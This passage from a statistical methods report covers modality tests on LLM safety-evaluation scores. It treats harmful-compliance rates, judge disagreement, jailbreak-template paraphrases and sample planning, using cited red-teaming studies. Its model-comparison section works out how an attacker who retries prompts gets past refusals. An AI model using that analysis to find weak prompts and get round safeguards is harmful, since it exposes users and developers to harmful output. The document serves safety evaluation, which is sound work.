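Those simulations also show that pooling data can make a mixture rule give the wrong answer. In one graded setting, BIC favoured two components in 90 of 100 datasets. The data combined 20 participants whose measurements had different amounts of noise, and a mixture of a narrow and a wide bell curve fits such data better than a single bell curve. Rescaling each participant's scores to a common noise level reduced the count from 90 to 0. Pooling prompt categories whose scores have different spreads should have the same effect.

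### What counts as one observation

All these error rates depend on the n scores being independent. For a test of one model, n is the number of independent prompts, however many responses the evaluator collects for each.

In *Unpredictable Safety*, Bugaud (2026) tested five models on 20 scenarios in each of seven domains, such as corruption or surveillance. Each model responded three times to each harmful request, giving 300 such responses per domain. Bugaud treats each model-scenario pair as the independent unit, which leaves 100 units per domain, and estimates uncertainty by resampling whole pairs. The resulting confidence intervals are about 1.4 times as wide as those from treating every response as independent.

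We can work out what this implies about the responses. If m responses to the same prompt have correlation r, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent responses by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)r.

An interval 1.4 times as wide means a variance about twice as large, so with m = 3 the correlation is about 0.5. The 300 responses give an estimate of the average about as precise as 150 independent responses would.

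Even the 100 pairs are not fully independent, because all five models received the same 20 scenarios. Bugaud's breakdown of the variance implies that two models' results on the same scenario have a correlation of about 0.4 after removing the averages for each model and domain. An evaluator testing one model in one domain has only 20 scenarios, which are too few to detect anything but a very wide gap.

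Treating related responses as independent does more damage in a modality test than in an average, because they form clumps. Suppose a model's scores are evenly spread, and an evaluator collects ten nearly identical responses to each of 20 prompts. The 200 scores form 20 tight clumps, so their dip is about the same as that of 20 scores, typically around 0.07. The software compares it with the cut-off for 200 scores, nearly 0.04, and wrongly rejects unimodality. *A Cross-Entropy Audit* cites simulations by Schütt and colleagues of a similar mistake in neuroscience. In those simulations, tests that allowed for the sampling of participants but not of stimuli rejected a true null hypothesis up to 60% of the time.

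Paraphrases have the same problem. Fifty requests, each worded in four ways, are much closer to 50 observations than to 200. The same applies to a request wrapped in several jailbreak templates.

A test of prompt averages avoids the problem of dependent scores if each average covers all the responses and paraphrases for one request. If the question is about single responses, the evaluator can pick one at random for each request, which gives independent scores from the distribution of single responses. Repeating the random choice, say, 100 times shows whether the result depends on which responses were picked, but the 100 p-values come from the same requests, so they don't count as separate evidence.

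### Planning the number of prompts

The dip test's 5% cut-off is about 0.5/√n for n prompts, so it equals the true dip d when n is about (0.5/d)². This is a rough starting point for choosing the sample size, because with fewer prompts the test will often miss the second mode.

| True distribution | True dip | Prompts at which the cut-off equals it |
|---|---|---|
| Two equal clusters, 6 standard deviations apart | 0.093 | 30 |
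| Two equal clusters, 4 standard deviations apart | 0.046 | 120 |
| Two equal clusters, 3 standard deviations apart | 0.017 | 900 |
| 95% at 0.2 and 5% at 0.8, standard deviation 0.05 in each | 0.015 | 1,100 |

The rule is too pessimistic when the trough is shallow, because random variation tends to make the sample's dip larger than the true one. Kreider found that 500 points were enough for the third case. The last row is more worrying because, with the 200 prompts of a typical small suite, the dip test has almost no chance of finding the smaller cluster, even though the two clusters are very distinct.

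Simulation gives better answers and works for any test. An evaluator can plan a suite as follows:

1. Describe the smallest second group that would matter, including its share, position and spread. For example, 5% of prompts might get scores around 0.8.
2. Describe some one-peaked alternatives that look similar. One should have the same 5% of high scores strung out along a tail instead of gathered at 0.8, and another should have a flat top.
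3. Generate artificial scores in the same way as the real ones. Draw the prompts first, then several responses to each, and then add the judge's errors and round to the judge's scale.
4. Run the whole planned analysis on each artificial dataset, including the treatment of zeros and ties and any correction for multiple tests.
5. Count the rejections. Increase the number of prompts until the test finds the second group in, say, 80% of the datasets, while keeping false alarms on every one-peaked alternative at or below the stated rate.

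With 1,000 artificial datasets, an estimated power of 80% is accurate to about 2.5 percentage points either way. A test that gives no false alarms in R datasets may still have a false-alarm rate above zero. The upper 95% limit on that rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/R), which is 0.3% for 1,000 datasets but 5.8% for 50.

When a group makes up 5% of prompts, how many of its members are in the sample matters as much as the choice of test. A suite of 200 prompts contains ten from the group on average, but about one suite in 40 contains fewer than five. The evaluator needs a little over 300 prompts for a 95% chance of getting at least ten.

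Adding more prompts like the ones the model answered would enlarge the group and make it easier to detect. This is a sensible way to study the weakness, but the group's share then applies only to the enriched suite, and a second mode there may partly result from choosing the prompts this way. The evaluator should therefore use fresh prompts for the test.

### Dividing a fixed budget between prompts and repeats

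Suppose an evaluator can collect at most 4,000 responses and wants to know whether the prompts' compliance rates form two groups. Collecting more responses per prompt makes each rate more precise but allows fewer prompts. The best number of responses per prompt depends on which groups the evaluator expects.

In the earlier example, half the prompts have a true rate of 0.35 and half have 0.65. With N responses per prompt, the noise in each observed rate has a standard deviation of √(0.2275/N), so we can treat the observed rates as two normal clusters centred 0.3 apart. The table gives the true excess-mass statistic, which is twice the dip, and its approximate cut-off, 1/√n for n prompts.

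| Responses per prompt | Prompts | Gap in standard deviations | Excess mass | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 200 | 2.8 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 40 | 100 | 4.0 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 80 | 50 | 5.6 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| 160 | 25 | 8.0 | 0.24 | 0.20 |

With ten responses per prompt, noise merges the two groups into one peak, however many prompts are used. The statistic first exceeds its cut-off at 80 responses per prompt. Using 160 barely improves the ratio of the statistic to its cut-off and leaves only 25 prompts to represent the whole range of hazardous requests. I would choose between 40 and 80 responses per prompt.

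A small, distinct group instead calls for more prompts with fewer responses each. Suppose that 95% of the prompts have a compliance rate of 0.05 and 5% have a rate of 0.9. Five responses per prompt are enough to tell the two groups apart most of the time, and the budget then covers 800 prompts. The expected numbers of prompts with 0 to 5 compliant responses are about 588, 155, 17, 4, 13 and 24, with a clear second peak at 5. For these counts, the test for grades from the previous section gives a misfit G of about 16, compared with 6.8 in the example where it narrowly rejected. With 20 responses per prompt, the budget would cover only 200 prompts, and the dip test would probably miss a group this small.

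If the evaluator doesn't know which case applies, a pilot with 20 responses to each of 50 prompts will give a rough idea of how the rates vary across prompts. The evaluator can then simulate several ways to split the remaining budget between new prompts and more responses per prompt. New prompts may take more work than new responses, since someone has to write and check them.

### Testing many models and categories

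Testing each of Bugaud's five models in each of the seven domains would take 35 modality tests. If every distribution had one mode and each test had a false-alarm rate of 5%, the evaluator would expect between one and two false alarms. If the tests were also independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 83%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so each of the 35 tests needs a p-value no higher than 0.05/35, or about 0.0014. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are related because all the models received the same prompts. The lower threshold also requires more bootstrap samples. If none of 999 samples has a statistic as large as the data's, the true p-value could still be as high as 0.003. To be confident that it is below 0.0014, the evaluator would need about 2,100 samples with none that large.

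Ameijeiras-Alonso and colleagues recommend controlling the false discovery rate when there are many tests. This is the expected share of rejections that are wrong. The usual method, from Benjamini and Hochberg, sorts the M p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that satisfies

p₍ᵢ₎ ≤ 0.05 × i/M.

The Benjamini-Hochberg method compares the k-th smallest of m p-values with a limit of 0.05k/m to keep the false discovery rate at or below 5%. It finds the largest p-value that is at or below its limit, then rejects the null hypothesis for that p-value and all smaller ones. Suppose ten tests give 0.0004, 0.002, 0.009, 0.013, 0.03, 0.08 and four larger values. The limits for the first six are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030, so the method rejects four. Bonferroni rejects two, and testing each at 0.05 without a correction rejects five. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is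 valid for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence.

I would use Bonferroni when each rejection leads to a claim about a named model, and control the false discovery rate when the tests only help to choose which categories to examine by hand. Running fewer tests also gives each one more power, so the evaluator could plan one main test per model and label the per-category results as exploratory.

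Testing for one mode, then two, and so on needs no correction for multiple tests. If there are truly two modes, the procedure reports more than two only if it wrongly rejects the hypothesis of two modes, which a well-calibrated test does at most 5% of the time.

### Which test to use

No test was best in every simulation. The bimodality coefficient, Fisher and Marron's test, and BIC on its own are poor choices for all the cases below. The evaluator should use the pilot data to choose a row of the table before seeing the final scores.

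| Scores and question | Test | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous scores with a rounded peak; one mode or more | Modified-curve excess-mass test | Misses many small groups; gives too many false alarms on flat scores |
| Continuous scores that are flat or may have a flat top | Dip test | Needs large, well-separated groups or many prompts |
| A small group far from the rest, on a scale with known limits | Silverman's test with the Hall and York correction | One or two isolated responses can cause a rejection; unsuitable if scores pile up at the ends |
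| One mode already rejected; two modes or more | Modified-curve excess-mass test with k = 2 | Power for a third mode can be very low at 200 prompts |
| Grades on a short scale, or counts of compliant responses | Test for grades with a fitted one-peaked distribution | Resample whole requests if several responses share one |
| Many exact zeros, other scores continuous | Dip test on all the scores, plus the share of zeros and a separate test of the rest | The separate test has only the non-zero scores to work with |
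| Repeated yes-or-no responses; how the true rates vary | Beta-binomial model against a mixture of two fixed rates | Count the modes of the chosen model; two components may make one peak |

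## What a detected mode tells an evaluator

When a test rejects a single mode, the result applies only to the combination of model, prompts, judge and sampling settings tested, and changing any of them can remove the second peak. The prompts may mix harm categories or benchmarks that the model treats differently, the judge may have created the gap, or the model may really behave in two ways. An evaluator can check each of these explanations, and more than one may be true.

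### Splitting by harm category

In Bugaud's seven-domain experiment, described earlier, the five models gave substantive harmful guidance in 14.7% of responses about human trafficking and 85.7% of responses about surveillance. Single models vary as much across domains. Gemma 3 complied with 8% of the trafficking requests and 93% of the surveillance requests, so a suite with equal numbers of each could produce two groups of scores for Gemma 3 even if its scores within each domain had one peak.

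The judge graded harmful guidance from 1 to 5. Bugaud reports the share of responses at or above grades 2, 3 and 4, and subtracting these figures gives the share at each grade.

| Domain | Grade 1 | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trafficking | 76.3% | 9.0% | 13.0% | 1.7% |
| Corruption | 54.7% | 23.6% | 18.4% | 3.3% |
| Environmental crime | 66.0% | 9.3% | 24.0% | 0.7% |
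| Elections | 59.7% | 15.3% | 15.7% | 9.3% |
| Labour | 33.3% | 17.0% | 44.0% | 5.7% |
| Science fraud | 24.3% | 6.0% | 48.0% | 21.7% |
| Surveillance | 12.0% | 2.3% | 29.0% | 56.7% |
| All seven | 46.6% | 11.8% | 27.4% | 14.2% |

The combined scores have peaks at grades 1 and 3. The mix of domains does not fully explain this, because labour, science fraud and surveillance each have a large second peak of their own. Only corruption clearly has a single peak. In elections, the second peak depends on a difference of one response (46 at grade 2 and 47 at grade 3).

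These rows still pool five models, and a domain can contain very different requests. Within labour, compliance was 0% for exploiting migrants and 84.4% for monitoring workers. Differences between domains account for 35.6% of the variance between model-scenario pairs, differences between scenarios in the same domain for 26.3%, and differences between models for 14.6%. An evaluator should therefore split the scores by model first, then by category, and then read the prompts in each group to see whether a narrower topic separates them.

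### Splitting by benchmark

Benchmarks differ in how they choose and word their prompts. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 open-weight models on four benchmarks. DeepSeek-R1-7B gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, 12.44% of those in XSTest and 0.22% of those in ToxiGen, a collection of hate speech. Pooling prompts with such different failure rates can easily produce two groups.

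The evaluator can record the source of every prompt and run the analysis separately for each source. Source and topic often overlap, so the most useful comparison is between prompts on the same topic from different benchmarks. If the two groups disappear when the topic is fixed, the benchmarks probably differ mainly in topic.

Some benchmarks also include harmless requests that look dangerous, and mixing these with hazardous ones can create a second mode by itself. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, measured how well 13 models separate the two kinds of request, using

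d′ = z(H) − z(F),

where H is the share of unsafe requests the model refuses, F is the share of safe requests it refuses, and z converts a share into standard deviations of a normal curve. A model that refuses 90% of unsafe requests and 10% of safe ones has d′ = 1.28 + 1.28, or 2.56.

The formula assumes that every request produces some tendency to refuse, and that these tendencies form two normal clusters with the same spread, one for safe requests and one for unsafe requests. d′ is the distance between the clusters' centres in standard deviations. By the 2s rule, an equal mix of safe and unsafe requests has two modes on this scale if d′ is above 2. It was above 2 for nine of the 13 models, including GPT-6 Astra at 3.14, and below 2 for the other four, including Llama-3.1-8B at 1.79. Nobody observes this tendency directly, and the three proprietary models answered only 28 to 30 of the requests.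 But a model that distinguishes safe from unsafe requests well should produce two groups on a mixed suite, and this would be a sign of good safety training.

### Scoring again with another judge

In Bugaud's data, grade 2 is less common than grade 3 in six of the seven domains. A trough at the same grade across such different topics could mean that the judge rarely uses that grade.

Bugaud had a second model grade 140 of the responses again. The two judges agreed on whether a response complied (grade 3 or higher) in 94.9% of cases. They gave the same harm grade to only 63.0% and differed by exactly one grade on another 34.8%. Moving a response from grade 1 to grade 2 doesn't change whether it counts as compliance, so the judges could agree on compliance even if only one judge's grades showed a trough. If the second judge had moved 16% of all the responses from grade 1 to grade 2, the combined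 shares would be 30.6%, 27.8%, 27.4% and 14.2%, with a single peak. Bugaud does not report which grades the judges disagreed about, so the trough may or may not appear with a different judge.

Judges tend to agree more about refusals than about harm. Al Hasan and Biswas compared the rates produced by two judges from different model families. The correlation between the judges was 0.990 for refusals of harmless prompts but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. Many of the models had harmful compliance rates close to zero, which can lower a correlation, but the judges' rates for Llama-3.1-8B still differed tenfold, at 0.11% and 1.12%. The judges disagreed most about partial disclaimers, indirect help and answers that open with a safety warning, which are the responses most likely to fall near an antimode.

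One of the researchers also read 50 XSTest responses on which, according to the paper, the judges disagreed, and reports agreeing with one judge on 47 and with the other on 41. The researcher can't agree with both judges on a response they labelled differently, so the two counts should total at most 50. They can't both be right unless the comparison merged some labels.

To check the judge, the evaluator should have a model from another family score the same responses, then rerun the test on the new scores. People should also grade a sample from each group and from the trough between them, without seeing the judge's scores. One judge may leave a category almost empty while another puts many responses in it, as the earlier example of eight judges showed.

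### Repeating the test on new prompts

If the second mode is still present after these checks, the evaluator should look for it again in prompts not used to find it. This test can be simpler because the first sample shows where the two peaks and the antimode are.

Before scoring the new prompts, the evaluator chooses three bands of equal width that don't overlap, one around each peak and one around the antimode, the low point between them. If the distribution has only one peak, the middle band holds at least as much probability as at least one of the outer bands. The evaluator therefore rejects unimodality only if the middle band has significantly fewer scores than each outer band.

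Suppose the new prompts put 60 scores in the left band, 12 in the middle and 25 in the right. If a score were equally likely to fall in the middle or right band, 12 or fewer of those 37 scores would fall in the middle about 2.4% of the time. The same calculation for the left and middle bands gives a probability far below 0.1%. Both probabilities are under 5%, so the test rejects unimodality. It needs no correction for making two comparisons, because it rejects only when both probabilities are under 5%.

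The new prompts should cover the same categories in the same proportions, but different people should write them if possible. A split that depended on one template or one author's wording may then disappear.

### Two regions in *The Instability of Safety*

*The Instability of Safety* has one of the more detailed public datasets for this question. It tests four models, each with between 7 and 12 billion parameters, on 491 prompts from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, for a total of 70,080 responses. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or compliance.

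The paper plots each prompt's compliance rate against its stability, the share of its 20 responses with the most common label. It describes two main regions but reports no modality test. Most prompts are in the upper left, with low compliance and high stability, while a smaller set in the centre and right has lower stability and varying compliance.

The formula for stability explains part of this pattern. If a prompt's compliance rate is r, its stability can't exceed the larger of r and 1 − r. A prompt with 10 compliant responses out of 20 has a stability of exactly 0.5, so the upper middle of the plot is always empty. A model that always refused some prompts and always complied with the rest would fill both upper corners. The paper describes no cluster in the upper right, so its second region consists of prompts that a model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies with, rather than prompts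 that reliably get past the safeguard.

The single responses have only one mode if partial help counts as the middle grade. For Llama 3.1 8B, 83.1% were refusals, 10.9% were partial and 5.9% were compliant. Two judges labelled the responses of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and both sets of counts fall steadily:

| Judge | Refusal | Partial | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30,453 | 2,597 | 1,955 |
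| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 28,136 | 3,954 | 2,915 |

The judges agreed on 89.1% of these responses, but most of that agreement was on refusals. At least one judge labelled 3,453 responses "compliant", and both judges did so for only 1,417 of them (41%).

#### How copyright requests could form a second group

Any second mode would therefore have to be in the prompts' compliance rates, and copyright requests could easily produce one. Keyword matching put 112 prompts in the copyright category. Their compliance rate was 45.9%, and 89.3% of them were unstable, meaning that fewer than 16 of a prompt's 20 responses had the same label.

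A set of prompts can have two clear modes even when each kind of prompt in it has only one. This would happen if every copyright prompt had a true compliance rate of 0.459 and each of the other 764 prompts had a rate of 0.01. With 20 independent responses per prompt, about 625 prompts would get no compliant responses, 126 would get one, 12 would get two, one would get three and one would get four. The number of prompts would then rise to about 20 at nine compliant responses before falling again.

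The copyright prompts' compliance rates are unlikely to be spread evenly from 0 to 1, which would produce a flat tail and no second peak. An even spread would put about 27 of the 112 prompts at 16 or more compliant responses. Every prompt at that level counts as stable, and only 12 prompts were stable.

These category figures need some caution because the paper doesn't name the model or judge used to produce them, and they don't match its totals. The percentages for copyright, hacking and misinformation work out to 100, 26 and 6 unstable prompts, or 132 together, but the paper reports at most about 125 for any model. The categories may overlap, or the figures may come from a different run. The keywords also left 292 prompts in an "other" category.

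HarmBench includes 100 copyright requests, so splitting the prompts by benchmark would probably give the same groups as splitting them by topic. To test whether benchmark or topic explains the modes, an analyst could compare the AdvBench prompts with the HarmBench prompts that aren't about copyright.

#### Which test the data allow

The code and data are public, so an evaluator could run the missing test. The unit of analysis is the prompt, and each prompt has between 0 and 20 compliant responses. The test for grades is the right choice for tied counts like these. In the example above, its misfit G would be about 50, far more than the 6.8 that was just enough to reject a single mode in the earlier example. The evaluator should run the test separately for each model, first on all the prompts and then without the copyright requests.

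Pooling responses from four temperatures could create false peaks. With five responses per temperature, a prompt that gets compliant responses only at the highest temperature could have a count of 5, and one that gets them at the two highest could have a count of 10. Running the test at a single temperature avoids this but leaves only five responses per prompt. A better dataset would have 20 or more responses per prompt at one temperature.

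The mix of settings also makes the beta-binomial and two-rate models a poor fit. At temperature 0, for example, Llama 3.1 8B gave identical text across all five seeds on 73.4% of prompts. The judge adds noise too. When Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical answers to a prompt, the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, still gave them mixed labels for 9 of 154 prompts. Such errors turn a compliance rate of exactly 0 or 1 into something in between and can partly fill a real trough between two modes.

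### Why behaviour may be graded

A model may have no split between refusing and complying because its developer trained it to give limited help. The safe-completion method of Yuan and colleagues, introduced earlier, does this through the reward in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which the model tries out responses and learns from their scores. Each response gets

r = h × s,

where h is its helpfulness and s is its safety, both from 0 to 1. A response that fully complies with the safety policy has s = 1, a severe violation has s = 0, and a minor or borderline violation is in between.

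Suppose a user asks a question whose answer has both legitimate and harmful uses. A bare refusal might score h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. A complete answer might score h = 1 and s = 0.2, for a reward of 0.2. A general explanation without operational detail might score h = 0.6 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.6, so training favours the explanation. Another question might allow more detail before s starts to fall. The best amount of detail therefore varies between prompts and can take many values.

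OpenAI changed its policy on illicit behaviour to match. Under the old policy, the model had to refuse any request for instructions and any prompt that closely resembled one. Under the new one, the decision depends on whether the response would materially lower the barrier to harm. For example, the model may give a broad overview of well-known car theft methods, but not a detailed guide. If the user states a clear intent to harm someone, the model should refuse to give even general information.

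This training should make the level of detail vary more gradually across responses, but harm scores may not follow, because a safe general explanation can score near zero, like a refusal. Since the reward penalises severe violations more than mild ones, the remaining harm scores might form a thin tail above a single mode near zero. Yuan and colleagues' main experiments can't confirm this shape. They collected four responses to each of about 9,000 prompts but scored the safety of each response only as 0 or 1.

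Other methods keep the split. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers a model during generation instead of retraining it, and aims to preserve the model's refusal boundary while making its refusals more explanatory and constructive. The steered model's harm scores could have the same two modes as before, even though its refusals would be more useful.

### What a single score hides

Gupta and Tanwisuth sorted about 2.4 million responses into six kinds of behaviour. They kept the users' requests fixed and changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives the model. The counts, which include responses without a system prompt, were:

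| Behaviour | Responses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 1,072,710 | 43.9% |
| Asking for clarification | 833,345 | 34.1% |
| Refusal | 395,026 | 16.2% |
| Safe help, such as a harmless alternative | 79,705 | 3.3% |
| Keeping to higher-priority instructions | 55,862 | 2.3% |
| Treating quoted text as data, not as instructions | 7,795 | 0.3% |

A harm scale would usually give a refusal, a clarifying question and a safe alternative the same lowest score. In this study, about 1.3 million responses fell into these three categories, and only 30% of them were refusals. Most of the study's requests tested conflicting instructions and weren't hazardous, so the proportions would differ in a hazard suite. Even so, a peak that an evaluator finds at the lowest score could consist mostly of clarifying questions rather than refusals.

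The system prompt also changes the sizes of the groups. Instructions to clarify raised the share of clarifying questions from 32.3% to 47.4%, and instructions to refuse raised refusals from 15.5% to 20.8%. A model tested without a system prompt may therefore have different modes than it does inside a product.

Limited help is especially hard to measure. A human rater checked 105 responses from three proprietary models and labelled 27 as safe help. The automated pipeline agreed on only five of these. It labelled 15 of the others as compliance, six as refusal and one as clarification. On a scale with refusal at the bottom and compliance at the top, the pipeline's labels would move most of the middle group to the two ends and make graded behaviour look all-or-nothing.

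Some of these ratings may be wrong. Gupta and Tanwisuth reviewed the disagreements and found that seven of the 15 responses labelled as compliance had no visible refusal or limit, so those seven may not have been safe help. The judge was also given the response without the request, which makes it hard to tell a complete answer from a deliberately limited one. An evaluator interested in partial help should give the judge the request too and have people check that category in particular.

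### Why failing to reject does not show one mode

A test can fail to reject a single mode because it has little power, as the previous section showed. More data raises the power, but no amount of data can establish that the true distribution has only one mode.

Donoho (1988), in *One-Sided Inference about Functionals of a Density*, explains how to get a lower limit on quantities such as the number of modes. The analyst starts with a set of distributions close to the data, wide enough to contain the true one with, say, 95% probability, and finds the smallest number of modes of any distribution in the set. The analyst can then be at least 95% confident that the true distribution has at least that many modes.

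One suitable set contains every distribution whose cumulative curve stays within 1.36/√n of the data's cumulative curve. For 200 scores, that distance is 0.096, so if the dip is larger than this, every distribution in the set has at least two modes. The earlier two-block example, with a dip of 0.1875, is well above this threshold. This method requires a larger dip than the dip test, which rejects a single mode at a dip of about 0.04 for the same sample size, but the same set can also give lower limits above two modes.

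The method can't give an upper limit on the number of modes, because the distributions consistent with a sample always include some with a huge number of tiny modes. Moving 0.01% of any unimodal distribution's probability into 100 very narrow spikes gives it at least 100 modes, yet a sample of 200 scores has a 98% chance of containing nothing from the spikes. No test could reliably tell the two distributions apart at this sample size. A larger sample would reveal these spikes, but even smaller ones could still go undetected.

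An upper limit requires an assumption about the shape of the distribution. *Optimal Confidence Bands for Shape-Restricted Curves* similarly notes that a useful confidence band around an unknown curve usually doesn't exist unless the analyst assumes something about the curve, such as a limit on how sharply it can bend.

An evaluator can still put useful limits on quantities other than the number of modes. If none of 200 independent prompts scores above 0.8, the upper 95% limit on the share of prompts scoring that high is 1.5%. This doesn't rule out a second group above 0.8, but it limits the group's size.

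The evaluator can also put an upper bound on how far the distribution is from having one mode. With 95% confidence, the true dip is at most the observed dip plus 1.36/√n. For 200 prompts and an observed dip of 0.02, this bound is 0.116, which is weak because a dip cannot exceed 0.25. For 5,000 prompts and an observed dip of 0.005, the bound is 0.024. Since the excess mass is twice the dip, moving at most 4.8% of the probability would be enough to leave a single mode in that case.

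### What each result changes

If the scores form two groups, the evaluator should report the share of prompts in each group and the typical score within it, because the overall mean may be close to very few of the scores. If the test doesn't reject a single mode, the evaluator can reasonably report the mean or median with a measure of spread, and should also state the limits just described. If the result depends on the judge or the scale, the evaluator should report both summaries.

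Two models with the same mean compliance rate can carry different risks when an attacker tries again after a refusal. Suppose Model E complies with every prompt 5.9% of the time. Model F complies 45.9% of the time on 12.8% of prompts and never on the rest, which also gives a mean of 5.9%. If responses are independent, five attempts per prompt would produce at least one compliant response on about 26% of prompts for Model E and 12% for Model F. After 20 attempts, the figures would be 70% and 13%. Model F is safer overall against repeated attempts, but an attacker who finds one of its weak prompts will usually succeed within two or three tries.

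The pass threshold matters little if it lies in an empty gap, as with Model A at the start of the report. In Bugaud's surveillance domain, the compliance rate was 88.0% with a threshold at grade 2 and 85.7% at grade 3, because few responses had a grade of 2. With a threshold at grade 4, the rate was 56.7%. For corruption, the three rates were 45.3%, 21.7% and 3.3%, so any one of them reported alone would mostly reflect the choice of threshold.

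The evaluator can also use the result to decide where further work would help most. If there are two groups, the evaluator should collect new prompts on the topics that separate them, and more responses to prompts near the antimode, because it is unclear which group those prompts belong to. If there is a single peak at refusal with a thin tail, harder prompts help most. If the scores form one broad hump in the middle, the evaluator might instead improve the grading to find out whether those answers are harmful.

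How many repeated responses a prompt needs depends on the temperature. In *The Instability of Safety*, a single response from Llama 3.1 8B matched the majority label across five responses on 98.7% of prompts at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. The paper also predicted which prompts were unstable from simple features such as word length and the number of sensitive terms. The predictions correctly ranked a stable prompt against an unstable one about 73% of the time, which could help an evaluator choose prompts for extra sampling. The extra responses should stay out of the main modality test, which needs the same number of responses for every prompt.

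### What to report

Both the antimode and the group sizes are estimates, so each needs an interval. The evaluator can resample whole prompts with replacement, say 2,000 times. Each time, they redraw the curve with just enough smoothing to leave two modes, then record the antimode and the share of prompts above it. The middle 95% of these values gives an approximate interval for each quantity. Because every curve is smoothed to have two modes, the intervals are not evidence that two modes exist.

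If the gap between the groups is almost empty, the antimode could be nearly anywhere within it, so its confidence interval will be wide. This matters little, because moving the antimode within the gap hardly changes the size of either group. If the antimode is fixed in advance, a standard confidence interval for a proportion is enough for the upper group's share. For example, if 24 of 200 prompts score above the antimode, that share is 12%, with a 95% interval of about 8% to 17%.

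A report on a modality test should include:

1. The model version, system prompt, temperature and date, and whether the evaluator tested the model directly or through a product. It should also explain how missing responses were scored. When Bugaud tested models through GitHub Copilot, 22 prompts repeatedly returned nothing, and he counted these as refusals.
2. The number of independent requests, with the number from each category and benchmark.
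3. The unit of analysis, the number of responses per prompt and the scoring formula, including the treatment of refusals.
4. The judge's version and instructions, the count for every grade, and its agreement with people and with a second judge, especially near the antimode.
5. A plot of the scores, with refusals shown separately.
6. The test and its settings, the statistic, the p-value, and the number of other tests run on the same data.
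7. If the test rejects a single mode, the position of each peak, the antimode with its interval, and the share of prompts in each group with its interval.
8. If it doesn't reject, the smallest second group that the test had an 80% chance of finding, and an upper limit on the share of prompts above a harmful score.
9. The pass rate at the chosen threshold and at one step on either side.
10. The results for each category, each benchmark, the second judge and the new prompts, including any in which the second mode disappeared.
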